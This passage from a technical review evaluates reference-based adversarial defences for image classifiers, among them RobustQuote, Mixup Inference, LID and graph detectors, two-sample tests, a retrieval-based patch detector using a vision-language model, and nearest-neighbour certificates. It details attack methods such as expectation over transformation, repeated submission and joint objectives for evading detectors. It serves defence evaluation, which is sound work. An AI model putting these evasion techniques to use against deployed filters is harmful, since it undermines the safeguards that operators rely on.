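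x̃ = P( Σ_c a_c V(r_c) )

Q, K, V and P are linear maps that the network learns, and D is the length of a token. The same formula as in RaCNN turns the scores s_c into the weights a_c. This is a form of cross-attention, in which one image determines the weights and other images supply the content. If the three classes are cat, dog and truck, with scores of 3, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so most of the new class token comes from the cat photograph.

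Nothing from the perturbed class token enters x̃ directly, but the attacker still influences x̃ because x determines the weights. An attack that swaps the scores for cat and dog makes 84% of x̃ come from the dog photograph. The class token can also pick up perturbed information from the patch tokens after the block, which in the main experiments came after the seventh of twelve layers and so left five in which this could happen.

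A rectification module is meant to clean the patch tokens by adding a correction to each. *RobustQuote* compares several versions. One identifies the input patches that look natural by their similarity to the reference patches, then uses them to correct the suspicious ones. Another builds the correction from the reference patches themselves. Neither version affects accuracy much. When Lemarchant and colleagues removed the module, accuracy changed by less than half a point under each of four attacks. Any gain from RobustQuote therefore comes almost entirely from replacing the class token.

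Lemarchant and colleagues trained the network with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that rewards the network for giving the same answer before and after an attack. With F(x, R) as the class probabilities for image x and references R, the main loss is

L = CE( F(x, R), y ) + β · KL( F(x + δ, R), F(x, R) )

The first term penalises a wrong answer on the clean image. The second, weighted by β = 2, measures how much the predictions for the attacked and clean images differ. Both terms use the same references. A smaller additional term trains the rectification module to keep its corrections on clean images at most half as long as those on attacked ones. The base model is DeiT3-T, a small transformer, trained with TRADES and without references, which makes it the right comparison for measuring what the references add.

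### Accuracy with the draw hidden and with the draw known

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 when the attacker doesn't know which references were drawn. The number after PGD or CW is the number of steps in the attack. CW here means PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss. ARD+PRM, an adversarial training method for vision transformers, was the strongest competing defence in every row.

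| Attack | Base model | ARD+PRM | RobustQuote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.41% | 80.57% | 78.54% |
| PGD-20 | 49.41% | 50.52% | 59.34% |
| PGD-100 | 49.38% | 50.46% | 60.10% |
| CW-20 | 46.19% | 47.62% | 59.87% |
| AutoAttack | 45.56% | 46.90% | 47.26% |

The 12.2-point lead in the abstract is RobustQuote's lead over ARD+PRM under CW-20. Under AutoAttack, its lead over ARD+PRM shrinks to 0.4 points and its lead over the base model to 1.7. The pattern is similar on ImageNette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes, where RobustQuote gains about 6 points over its base model under PGD and CW but 1.3 under AutoAttack.

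Lemarchant and colleagues also let the attacker compute the perturbation with the exact references that RobustQuote would then use. Accuracy under PGD and CW fell by 3.8 to 12.8 points, to within 0.8 points of the base model. The largest fall must be for CW-20 on CIFAR-10, because a fall that large under any other attack would have left RobustQuote well below the base model. RobustQuote's gain over the base model there was 13.7 points, so 12.8 of them depended on the attacker not knowing which references would be drawn, and about 0.9 remained when the attacker knew.

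The smallest fall, 3.8 points, is harder to reconcile with the rest. RobustQuote's narrowest lead over its base model under these attacks was 5.8 points, so a fall of 3.8 would leave a lead of at least 2, which is more than 0.8. Either one setting kept a small gain or the tests in which the attacker knew the draw came from different runs. In both cases the remaining gain is small, and the article claims only parity with a TRADES-trained DeiT when the attacker knows the references.

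### What "unknown to the attacker" means

According to its abstract, *RobustQuote* draws references from a changing "pool unknown to the attacker". Most readers would take this to mean that the attacker has never seen the pool. The abstract also describes the informed attacker as "aware of the reference set", which seems to mean an attacker who knows the pool but not which references are drawn from it.

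The published peer-review record of *RobustQuote* gives a different account. A reviewer pointed out that robustness dropped by about 10% when the attacker knew the references, and asked for a discussion. The authors replied that the drop occurred only when the attacker knew the exact references used for the prediction. In all the other experiments, they wrote, the attacker knew the reference set (CIFAR-10 or ImageNette) but not which references were drawn from it. The final article also gives its standard attacker the weights and the whole reference dataset. The 12.2-point lead was therefore measured against an attacker who knew the reference set, and the parity result against one who also knew which references were drawn.

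The lead therefore doesn't require a secret pool of reference images. However, none of these experiments tested a secret pool, so they provide no evidence that hiding the pool as well would add anything. The authors' remedy for leaks is to choose the references on the server after the user submits an image, and to prevent users from supplying their own.

The review also found that all images in a batch share one draw to save computation. A test on 10,000 images in batches of 64 would use only 157 draws, so its results would depend more on chance than if each image had its own draw. An attacker who gets several images into the same batch faces a single draw for all of them. Setting the batch size to one avoids both problems but makes the system slower.

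### Signs that the attack made poor use of the pool

An attacker who knows the pool may still run an attack that uses only a small part of it. In the main experiments, Lemarchant and colleagues used one set of references to compute the perturbation and another to classify the result, so the 59.87% measures how well a perturbation made for one draw carries over to a different draw. An attacker with the whole pool could instead look for a perturbation that works on many draws.

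The effect of extra steps supports the same conclusion. PGD with 100 steps left 60.10% of images correctly classified, slightly more than PGD with 20 steps. The paper explains that the better an attack fits one set of references, the worse it does on another. If so, the attack is overfitting, and the attacker can correct this by using more references.

Lemarchant and colleagues concede that attacks doing less damage with more steps is a symptom of gradient obfuscation, but argue that their defence doesn't hide its gradients, because attacks succeed when the draw is known. They are right about a single draw, but when the draw is unpredictable, the gradient from one sample may be a poor guide to what works on average across draws. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* counts this as a form of obfuscation, called stochastic gradients.

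The article's other checks are weak evidence. The Square attack, which tries random changes and uses only the model's outputs, left accuracy at 65.36%, higher than PGD did. This normally suggests that a model's gradients are useful, but new references also change the outputs from one query to the next, making it harder to tell which of the attack's changes helped. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) warn in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that randomness directly degrades this class of attack as a testing tool.

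In another check, the authors raised the PGD budget to 128/255, which left accuracy at 2.84%. That budget is large enough to turn every test image into the same grey square, which alone would reduce accuracy to about 10% on ten equally common classes. A strong attack should reach 0%, so PGD was still failing on some images.

A targeted version of PGD, which pushes the image towards a chosen wrong class, left only 50.34% of images correctly classified, 9 points less than PGD-20. AutoAttack includes this attack, so the base model's accuracy under the targeted attack must be at least its AutoAttack accuracy of 45.56%, and RobustQuote's lead is at most 4.8 points. The authors suggest that aiming at one class lets the attack concentrate on one reference. The perturbation may also be more likely to work on a new draw, because every draw contains a reference from the target class.

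AutoAttack also attacks each image several times, and the system draws new references each time, so the attacker can benefit from the weakest draw. The 47.26% result therefore reflects both better attacks and extra chances, and the article doesn't separate the two. With one later placement of the block, accuracy was 63.93% under CW-20 but only 41.01% under AutoAttack, which is below the base model's. A developer who tuned the design on CW alone would have preferred that version.

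### Expectation over transformation

The standard way to attack a randomised model is expectation over transformation (EOT), which looks for a change that works on average over the model's random choices. For randomly drawn references, the attacker's goal is

maximise E_R [ L( F(x + δ, R), y ) ] over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so the attacker can estimate the gradient from n sampled draws:

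∇ E_R [ L( F(x + δ, R), y ) ] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ L( F(x + δ, Rᵢ), y )

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives the same formula for any classifier with internal randomness. To use it against RobustQuote, the attacker samples n sets of references by the defender's rule, with one image per class in each set. They compute the gradient for the same attacked image with each set, average the gradients and take one PGD step, then sample new sets for the next step. The final test has to use draws that were not used in the attack.

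A small example shows why averaging gradients over draws can succeed where attacking a single draw fails. Suppose the attacker can change two numbers by amounts a and b, each between −1 and 1, and there are two equally likely draws. The system makes a mistake on the first draw if 3a + 2b is more than 1.5, and on the second if −3a + 2b is more than 1.5. An attack on the first draw alone sets a and b to 1, which gives 5 on that draw but −1 on the second, where it fails. Taking more steps doesn't change this. The gradients for the two draws are (3, 2) and (−3, 2), which average to (0, 2). An attacker who follows the average leaves a at 0 and sets b to 1, which gives 2 on both draws, so the attack always succeeds.

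Averaging can't defeat every random draw, though. In the earlier coin-toss example, with a class-B reference at either −4 or 4, the two draws require shifts in opposite directions, so no single shift works for both. Hiding the draw then gives protection that EOT doesn't remove. How much RobustQuote gains from hiding its draw depends on whether its draws share a weakness, as in the example with a and b, or require conflicting shifts, as in the coin toss.

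Different draws of references may share a weakness. RobustQuote classifies 78.54% of clean images correctly with fresh references for each prediction, within a point of the base model. This would be unlikely unless one photograph of a dog usually worked about as well as another. To shift the attention weights towards "dog", an attacker has to bring Q(x) closer to K(r) for the dog reference, and a direction that does this for one dog should do it for many. *RobustQuote* argues that a different set of references will give drastically different results. That may hold for perturbations made for one draw, but the clean accuracy suggests it isn't true in general.

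The article also says that each class needs enough images to withstand "expectation-based attacks", but it reports no EOT result. It calculates that 5,000 images in each of ten classes allow about 10³⁶ combinations (the correct figure is closer to 10³⁷), too many for a blind search. EOT estimates the average gradient over the possible draws, so it doesn't need to find the right combination. The error in that estimate depends on how many draws the attacker samples and how much their gradients vary. The number of possible draws hardly matters, just as a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one.

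A limited search found no EOT attack on RobustQuote, no other independent test of it and no successor from 2025 or 2026. The code became public during the review, so running an EOT attack is feasible. On CIFAR-10 under the CW loss, the best possible attack by someone who knows only the pool could reduce accuracy to anywhere between the published 59.87% and about 47%, the result when the attacker knows the draw. The lower figure assumes that the known-draw attack was close to optimal.

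### Image quilting and Mixup Inference

Earlier defences that used randomly chosen clean images lost most or all of their measured robustness when attacked in this way. Image quilting, one of several input transformations that Guo and colleagues proposed in 2018, picks clean patches at random from close matches. Dubey and colleagues used it for comparison. An attacker can use EOT to handle the random choices and, as with nearest-neighbour voting, a differentiable approximation to replace the step that has no useful gradient.

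*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports that the defence of Guo and colleagues had 0% accuracy under attack on ImageNet. The attack typically changed a pixel value by 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, or little more than one level out of 255. The attacker knew the whole defence and the distribution of its random choices, but not the choices themselves. The paper's summary gives one figure for the whole set of transformations, so it doesn't show how hard quilting alone was to defeat.

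*Mixup Inference* (Pang, Xu and Zhu, 2019) is a closer precedent, because its attackers also knew the pool of images but not which ones would be drawn, and its results can be compared with a base model. The method blends the input with randomly chosen clean images and averages the classifier's outputs over many blends. In the best-performing version, each blend is 60% input and 40% clean image, and the clean images come from classes other than the one the network first predicts. This reduces a perturbation of 8/255 to 4.8/255, but it also weakens the image's own content by the same factor, so the method relies on mixup training to keep the network's outputs proportionate to the blend.

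The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The base model, which had mixup and adversarial training, scored 42.5%.

| Attack on Mixup Inference | Accuracy | Gain over base model |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious attack | 63.3% | 20.8 points |
| Adaptive attack by Pang and colleagues | About 57% | About 14.5 points |
| Attack by Tramèr and colleagues | 43.9% | 1.4 points |

The two adaptive attacks average different things. Tramèr and colleagues found from the source code that the original attack computed a separate perturbation for each random blend and then averaged the perturbations, which doesn't help if each one is ineffective. They instead averaged the gradient over the blends at every step, choosing new images each time, and ran 50 steps. They thought more steps or repetitions would probably reduce accuracy further, but stopped there because the defence was slow to run.

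The oblivious results also suggest that the clean images contributed little. Pang and colleagues tested random transformations that use no references on the same base model. Adding noise gave 53.5%, random rotation gave 55.9%, and the random cropping method of Guo and colleagues gave 60.3%. These transformations therefore achieved most of the 20.8-point gain against an attack aimed at a different model, and the defence with references scored only 3 points higher than the best of them.

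RobustQuote may hold up better than Mixup Inference did. Mixup Inference averages many random images in every prediction, which also gives the attacker a steady gradient, and Tramèr and colleagues note that they needed no separate EOT step. RobustQuote uses one draw per prediction, so the attacker has to do the averaging. But the defence ME-Net, which randomly discards pixels and reconstructs the image, also made only one random choice per prediction. Averaging gradients over 40 choices cut its accuracy from 35% to 15%, and from 50% to 32% for an adversarially trained version. Adversarial training alone gives the same kind of network over 40%, so adding ME-Net had made the network weaker.

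Testers can also check whether randomness withholds information the attacker needs or only disrupts the attack. Lucas and colleagues ran a similar experiment on DiffPure, which adds random noise to an image and uses an image generator to remove it. Accuracy under a standard attack was 88% with fresh noise for every prediction, 83% with two alternating noise patterns and 67% with one fixed pattern. With two patterns, the attacker meets both within two steps and could average over them. If averaging brought accuracy back towards 67%, most of the gain from randomness would come from disrupting the attack. If accuracy stayed near 83%, attacking one pattern really would conflict with attacking the other. The same experiment on RobustQuote would need only two fixed draws of references.

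### Repeated submission

As in the coin-toss example, an attacker who fails against one random draw can submit the same image again. If a perturbation succeeds on a fresh draw with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each try succeeds with probability p = 0.2, the chance of at least one success is 49% after three tries and 89% after ten. Lucas and colleagues call this the nag factor, after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. The attacker needs no gradients and doesn't have to improve the image between tries. The nag factor matters most where attempts take little effort, failure carries little risk and one success is enough, as when someone tries to get a picture past an upload filter. A system that labels every frame of a video gives the attacker a new draw with each frame.

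Lucas and colleagues measured the effect on randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results into votes of different sizes. For every size, including the 100 copies that the original defence used, accuracy fell as the attacker made more attempts. A version that reused the same noise every time kept the same accuracy, because resubmitting an image always gives the same answer.

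Defences with the same accuracy on a single draw can differ widely in accuracy when an attacker submits each image repeatedly. An accuracy of 80% could mean that the attack always works on a fifth of the images and never on the rest, in which case accuracy is still 80% after ten tries. If instead every image has a 20% chance of failing on each draw, only 11% of images are classified correctly all ten times. For RobustQuote, the published 59.87% could correspond to anything from 59.87% down to 0.6% after ten tries. To narrow this range, a tester has to record how often each image fails over many draws.

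Retries can push accuracy below the known-draw figure. Suppose there are ten equally likely draws, and an image withstands every allowed change under nine of them but can be attacked under the tenth. An attacker who knows the draw but gets only one try succeeds 10% of the time. An attacker who prepares for the weak draw and submits the image ten times succeeds 65% of the time, without knowing which draw is in use. Resubmitting an image doesn't help against the base model, which has no random draws, so a defence that keeps almost no gain over it when the draw is known could do worse than the base model against an attacker who retries.

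### Voting over several draws

A defender can respond by classifying each image with several independent draws of references and returning the majority label. If a perturbation fools 20% of draws, it fools a majority of eleven only 1.2% of the time, and the chance that at least one of ten submissions succeeds falls from 89% to 11%. But if it fools 60% of draws, voting helps the attacker by raising the chance of success on one submission from 60% to 75%. Voting makes the more common result more likely, so it protects an image only if the attacker can't find a perturbation that fools more than half of the draws.

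EOT is designed to find that kind of change. With more draws in the vote, the outcome depends less on chance, and the system behaves more like a fixed classifier that anyone with the pool can imitate. In the smoothing experiments, attacking fresh noise and attacking fixed noise gave the same accuracy from about five copies onwards. Voting can therefore protect against retries, but it removes most of the benefit the hidden draw was meant to add, and any gain left after a large vote comes mainly from the references and the averaging.

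Computation is a smaller obstacle than the timings suggest, because a defender could process the references in advance. In a test with CIFAR-10 images in batches of 64, *RobustQuote* took 170 milliseconds per inference, compared with 66 for the plain transformer. Most of the extra work is processing the references. Their tokens at the RobustQuote block don't depend on the input, so a defender could compute them once for the whole pool and look them up for each vote. This would be harder with 1,000 classes, since every draw needs a reference from each class.

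### Fixing the draw for each input

A defender can also prevent retries by combining the submitted image file with a secret key and using the result to choose the references. The attacker couldn't predict the draw without the key, and submitting the same file again would give the same references and the same label.

However, an attacker can get a new draw by changing one pixel value by one level, which leaves the perturbation almost as effective. Ten such variants would have about the same 89% chance of success as ten submissions with fresh draws. Rounding the pixel values before choosing the references would make some variants share a draw, but the attacker could change the image slightly more to cross a rounding boundary. Fixing one draw per user has a similar weakness if an attacker can open many accounts.

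The defender could go further and use one secret draw of references for everyone. Attackers could then no longer get a lucky draw by resubmitting an image or trying small variants of it. But an image that succeeded would keep working against every user until the defender replaced the references. Lemarchant and colleagues criticise ordinary adversarial training for this same weakness, and propose changing the references as the solution. A fixed draw also gives attackers time to learn about it through queries. If it leaked, the results for attackers who know the draw suggest that RobustQuote's accuracy would return to roughly that of its base model.

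## Testing detectors that compare an input with stored examples

Some defences use stored examples to reject a suspicious input instead of correcting its label. Such a detector scores how unusual the input is compared with the examples, and blocks it or passes it to a person if the score is above a threshold. DkNN's credibility scores can serve the same purpose. One detector, based on local intrinsic dimensionality, failed even against an attacker who knew nothing about it. The designers of two newer ones, a graph-based detector and a detector of adversarial patches, did not test them against an attacker with full knowledge, so their results don't show whether these would fail too.

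An attacker who obtains the defender's stored examples learns what kind of input will pass the detector. The input must resemble the examples if they are clean images, or resemble none of them if they are known attacks.

### Fooling the classifier and the detector at once

An attacker who faces a detector needs one change that does two jobs. Let s(x, R) be the detector's score for image x with references R, where a higher score is more suspicious, and let t be the threshold. The attacker needs a δ within the budget such that

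label(x + δ) ≠ y and s(x + δ, R) ≤ t

Gradient attacks usually combine the two conditions into a joint objective:

minimise ℓ(x + δ) + α · s(x + δ, R)

The term ℓ falls as a wrong label becomes more likely, and α sets the balance between causing a wrong label and evading the detector. If α is too small, the detector catches the image, and if α is too large, the image keeps its correct label. The attacker therefore tries many values of α, or works at each step on whichever goal the image does not yet meet.

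The same change to an image can fool both the classifier and the detector. Suppose the attacker has a stored clean photograph of a truck and alters a picture of a cat until its embedding matches the truck's. The classifier then returns "truck", and a detector that compares only these embeddings does not flag the image. The attack is harder if the detector compares embeddings at several layers, as DkNN does.

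Once a detector is added, testers have to count an attack as successful only if the classifier mislabels the image and the detector accepts it. This is harder than causing a misclassification alone, so adding a detector can't lower robust accuracy against the best possible attack, but the detector also rejects some clean images. A detector that blocked 10% of all images at random would raise robust accuracy from 0% to 10% without comparing anything. A gain is therefore evidence that the stored examples help only if it exceeds what random rejection would achieve at the same false-alarm rate.

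### Local intrinsic dimensionality

If points are scattered evenly, doubling the radius of a circle on a flat sheet quadruples the number of points inside it, while doubling the radius of a ball in three-dimensional space multiplies the number by eight. How fast the number of neighbours grows with distance therefore gives an estimate of how many dimensions the data fill around a point. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) proposed using this estimate, known as LID, to detect attacks. They expected an adversarial image to lie just off the data manifold, with neighbours from several parts of it, and so to have a higher LID than a clean image.

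With r₁ to r_k as the distances from x to its k nearest references, the estimate is

LID(x) = −[ (1/k) Σᵢ log( rᵢ / r_k ) ]⁻¹

The estimate of local intrinsic dimensionality is 1.7 for an input whose four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. It is 10.5 when the distances are 8, 9, 9.5 and 10, because an input about equally far from all its neighbours looks high-dimensional. The estimate depends only on the ratios between the distances, so an attacker who knew the references could lower it by picking one to approach. Reducing the smallest distance in the second example from 8 to 2, with the others unchanged, cuts the estimate to 2.3.

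The detector takes its references from a random batch of 100 clean images. It computes LID at every layer of the network and combines the values into one score using a logistic regression trained on clean, noisy and attacked images. In the experiments, the batch also contained the clean originals of the attacked images, which a deployed detector would not have.

Ma and colleagues report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50%. For the CW attack, the AUC was 99.24% on MNIST, 98.94% on CIFAR-10 and 97.60% on SVHN.

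Ma and colleagues then attacked the detector with a joint objective that included the LID at one late layer. When the detector used only that layer, the attack failed on 100% of 1,000 MNIST images, 95.7% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of 1,000 SVHN images. When the detector used all layers, the attack failed every time. They describe the attacker as white-box but do not specify in the main text whether the attacker had the reference batch that the detector would use.

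*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* points out that the attack should always have succeeded, because it had no limit on the size of the change, so these failures mean that the search got stuck. The gradient is based on the distances to the image's current neighbours, but those neighbours change as the image changes, so the gradient is a poor guide to the best set of neighbours. Ma and colleagues had given their attacker a detector term that it could not use.

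#### An attack that ignores the detector

The attack in *Obfuscated Gradients* drops the detector term and targets only the classifier, continuing until the network gives the wrong label with high confidence. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.015, or about 4 levels out of 255, this reduced the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 2%. The detector passed 97% of the attacked images as harmless, compared with 98% of clean ones.

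The detector therefore rejected 3% of attacked images and 2% of clean ones, which is hardly better than rejecting images at random. If rejected images count as caught, the defended system handled about 5% of attacked images correctly. The 5% in the paper's summary table may come from this result, although the table gives a budget of 0.031.

The attack succeeded even though the attacker had no references and ignored the detector. The detector therefore also fails against an attacker with full knowledge, and keeping the reference batch secret would not have helped. The original tests probably did not reveal this because their adversarial examples stopped close to the boundary between classes, where an image's neighbours come from more than one class. A high-confidence attack pushes the image further into the wrong class, where its neighbours are much the same as those of a clean image of that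 class.

Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, also varied the confidence of oblivious attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They found that LID had limited power to characterise the results and was ineffective for images made against a different network. Ma and colleagues, however, mainly aimed to describe adversarial examples and presented their detector as a proof of concept.

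### The latent neighbourhood graph

LID reduces the neighbourhood to a list of distances from the input. Abusnaina, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection Using Latent Neighborhood Graph*, also use the distances between the neighbours. Their detector finds the five stored examples closest to the input in the classifier's last hidden layer, then the five closest to each of those, and makes a graph from a selection of them. The input is linked to every other node. For two neighbours i and j at distance d(i, j), the strength of the link is

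A(i, j) = 1 / (1 + exp( −t · d(i, j) + θ ))

The system learns t and θ during training and keeps only links above a cut-off, which corresponds to a maximum distance. A graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each linked node, then classifies the whole graph as clean or adversarial.

The best version of this detector stores every clean reference with an adversarial copy, so an attacker who obtains the store learns both what to imitate and what to avoid.

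Abusnaina and colleagues define their white-box attacker as one who knows the method and has the entire training and reference sets, but not the detector's parameters. Because the neighbour search is deterministic, this attacker knows which references the detector will select, but lacks the network that classifies the resulting graph. Their attack adds a term to the CW objective that pushes the image's embedding away from the adversarial examples in its current graph, and rebuilds the graph at every step. The ordinary CW attacker in the table is oblivious to the detector, and all figures are AUCs.

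| Dataset | Stored examples | Ordinary CW attack | CW attack using the references |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean and adversarial | 89.74% | 84.38% |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean only | 89.91% | 80.77% |
| ImageNet | Clean and adversarial | 86.05% | 86.49% |
| ImageNet | Clean only | 81.24% | 81.64% |
| STL-10 (small photographs) | Clean and adversarial | 93.95% | 91.13% |

On ImageNet, the attacker with the references did slightly worse than the one without, which suggests the attack is weak. The attack never uses the detector's score. To evade the detector, it adds a term that pushes the image away from stored attacks, but this doesn't necessarily bring the image closer to clean ones. The clean-only rows are even weaker evidence, because a clean store contains no attacks for this term to push away from, so the attacked images were presumably made against the mixed store.

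A different oblivious attack reduced detection far more than the informed one did. When Abusnaina and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 detector on CW images and tested it on AutoAttack, the AUC was 58.47%, compared with 84.03% when they trained it on AutoAttack. An attacker may therefore gain more by guessing which attack the defender did not train on than this white-box attacker gained from the whole reference set. In the same experiments, LID had an AUC of 55.60% on CIFAR-10 against a version of the CW attack. Ma and colleagues had reported 98.94% with a different network and attack settings.

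A full-knowledge test would also give the attacker the detector's weights and include the detector's actual score in the joint objective. The cut-off that turns links on and off has no useful gradient, but the attacker could use the smooth link strengths in its place when computing gradients. A second attack could start from stored clean images of a wrong class and imitate their embeddings. The article tests neither attack, so its AUCs don't measure performance under full knowledge.

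### Two-sample tests

A statistical test can compare a group of inputs with a set of clean references and ask whether both came from the same distribution. The usual measure is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). With k(a, b) as a similarity between two images, x and x′ as references and y and y′ as recent inputs, it is

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 · E[k(x, y)]

The statistic is close to zero if inputs resemble references as much as they resemble each other. To set the threshold, the system pools the inputs and references, splits them at random many times and recomputes the statistic for each split. If it raises an alarm only when the original statistic exceeds 95% of the recomputed ones, clean groups cause false alarms about 5% of the time. This holds only while normal traffic resembles the references, so a user who uploads only pictures of dogs could trigger the alarm.

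Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) show in *USAD* how much such tests depend on the number of inputs. An MMD detector caught 91.43% of attacked groups of 100 images, but only 59.30% of groups of 20. USAD also compares how widely the two groups' embeddings are spread and how they respond to random noise, and it caught nearly all attacked groups of ten at a budget of 4/255. Zhou and colleagues also tested groups that mixed clean and attacked images, with as few as 20% attacked. An attacker may need only one success, and attacking one image in every ten would keep the share below the range they tested.

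There is also a theoretical argument that these tests resist informed attackers. Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025), in *DDAD*, prove for a two-class case that

error on attacked images ≤ error on clean images + d(clean, attacked)

where d is a measure of the difference between the two distributions. They infer that an attacker who makes the attacked images look statistically clean also gives up some power to fool the classifier. The inequality is correct, but the detector doesn't measure d. It estimates MMD from a limited number of images, with a similarity based largely on the classifier's embeddings, and the attacker only has to lower that estimate. Altered cats whose embeddings matched those of assorted clean photographs could keep it low while the classifier got every label wrong, and d would still be large.

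Both papers report that their detectors withstand adaptive attacks, which DDAD also describes as white-box. An attack can be called adaptive or white-box even if the attacker didn't have the defender's own references. As with web-scale retrieval, a large substitute sample from the same source may work almost as well for the attacker as those references. A stronger attack would optimise all the images in a group together, using the group's statistic as the detector term.

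### A store of known patches

An adversarial patch is a small region, such as a printed sticker, that the attacker can fill with any pattern. The attacker's budget limits the patch's area instead of how much each pixel can change. *Don't Lag, RAG* (Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues, 2025), a workshop poster, presents a detector that finds patches by comparing an image with a database of earlier patches.

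The researchers collected patches from several published attacks and pasted them onto ordinary photographs at random positions and scales. They then cut each photograph into a five-by-five grid and stored the CLIP embeddings of the patches and of the cells the patches touched. The database held 3,500 pairs of patches and images.

To check a new image, the system divides it into the same grid and looks for cells whose cosine similarity to a stored embedding is at least 0.77. It retrieves the closest patches and attacked photographs and gives them, with the new image, to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text. The system prompts the model for a yes or no on whether the new image contains an adversarial patch, and uses that output as the verdict. No part of the system needs training.

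On 400 ImageNet photographs, half of them with patches, accuracy reached 95% with UI-TARS-72B-DPO, a model with public weights, and 98% with Google's Gemini 2.0. Much of that accuracy came from the stored examples. With an instruction but no examples, accuracy was 58%, against 50% for guessing. A version that flagged cells by similarity alone, with no model, scored between 55% and 64%.

No experiment included an attacker who knew the database. The test patches came from two published attacks designed to fool classifiers, one of which had also supplied patches for the database. The 95% accuracy was therefore measured against an oblivious attacker using familiar methods. Kazoom and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a representative database and show that it can miss a patch that blends into a noisy background.

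An attacker with the database could use the joint objective, which requires the patch to fool the classifier while keeping every cell it touches below a similarity of 0.77 to every stored embedding. CLIP is public and its similarities have useful gradients, so the attacker could optimise both conditions together. If no cell reached the threshold, the search would return no relevant examples. The vision-language model would then have to rely on the instruction alone, which gave 58% accuracy on ordinary patches, so the attacker might not need to fool that model.

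Keeping the database secret would probably not prevent this, because an attacker can build a substitute by running the same published attacks. The defender can add new patches without retraining, but only after somebody has noticed them. The attacker can then optimise against the larger database. To measure how much protection remains, a tester could give one attacker the real database and another a substitute, and record how often each finds a patch that fools the classifier and gets past the complete detector.

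## Checking for robustness that does not need secret references

The accuracy figures in the earlier sections come from attacks, so a better attack could lower any of them. If a classifier returns the label of the nearest reference, the defender can prove that no perturbation below a certain size will change the label. The proof doesn't depend on what the attacker knows, so it still holds if the defender publishes every reference.

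### The nearest-neighbour certificate

Suppose the nearest reference of the input's own class is at distance a, and the nearest reference of any other class is at a larger distance b. By the triangle inequality, moving the input by r increases the first distance to at most a + r, and brings no reference of another class closer than b − r. The label therefore stays the same as long as

a + r < b − r, or r < (b − a)/2

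The limit (b − a)/2 is the certified radius. In the first example on a line, a was 3 and b was 5, so the radius is 1, which is exactly the distance to the border.

If the system compares embeddings, the defender also needs to know how far a change in the pixels can move the embedding. A network f has Lipschitz constant L if, for every image x and change δ,

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖δ‖₂

A perturbation of length r then moves the embedding by at most L · r, so the certified radius is (b − a)/(2L). With a = 3, b = 5 and L = 4, it is 0.25.

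Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) prove the bound for L = 1 in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*. They leave out votes among several neighbours, where they expect a more complicated and possibly looser bound, but the same argument gives a simple version. With k = 5, three votes are enough to win, so the defender can take a as the distance to the third-nearest reference of the input's class, and b as the distance to the third-nearest reference from all the other classes combined.

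The certificate guarantees that the label won't change, but the label may be wrong. Certified accuracy is therefore the share of test images that the defence labels correctly and that have a radius above the budget. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy against a known-draw attacker, while an attack gives an upper bound. The guarantee requires an exact search. The defender has to recompute the certificate after adding reference images, because a new image of another class can reduce b.

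### Why the bound can be loose

With a = 3 and b = 5, the certificate is 1 whatever the directions of the two references from the input, but the distance to the border between them depends on those directions. If d is the distance between the references, the border is (b² − a²)/(2d) from the input. That is 1 if the references lie on opposite sides of the input, 1.37 if their directions are at right angles, and 4 if they lie in the same direction. A defender can get a tighter certificate by pairing the nearest same-class reference with each reference of another class, applying this formula to each pair, and keeping the smallest result.

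The Lipschitz constant can shrink the certified radius much more. It must hold for every pair of images, although the network may stretch distances far less near a particular photograph. A common way to get a valid L is to multiply the layers' constants. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give L = 1,024, which reduces the radius in the example to about 0.001. Rescaling the embeddings doesn't help, because halving them all halves both L and b − a.

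A certificate in one norm can also be weak in another. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on a 784-pixel digit guarantees robustness only to ℓ∞ changes below about 0.018, but the attacks on DkNN used ℓ∞ budgets of 0.2 or more.

### References that change between predictions

If the system samples its references, a, b and the certificate all depend on the draw. Suppose that a is 3 under two equally likely draws, while b is 5 under one and 3.4 under the other. The radii are 1 and 0.2. Averaging them gives 0.6, which would make the image look safe at a budget of 0.5, although the guarantee covers only one of the two draws at that budget. The tester should compute the radius for each draw separately and report the share of image-draw pairs whose radius exceeds the budget.

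A guarantee that covers every possible draw has to use the distance to the furthest same-class image the system could draw and the distance to the nearest image of another class. In a varied class, the first distance will often exceed the second, leaving no guarantee. RobustQuote, which merely matched its base model when the attacker knew the draw, needs a different proof because it blends its references using attention.

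### Certified results on handwritten digits

Sitawarin and Wagner tested the certificate on MNIST. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, and built the compressing half so that L was 1. An extra training term pushed the embeddings of different classes apart. They then computed the certificate at several layers and on the raw pixels.

| What the system compares | Clean accuracy | Mean certified radius | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1 |
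|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 96.83% | 0.957 | 81.0% | 40.6% |
| First layer | 97.01% | 0.858 | 80.0% | 35.7% |
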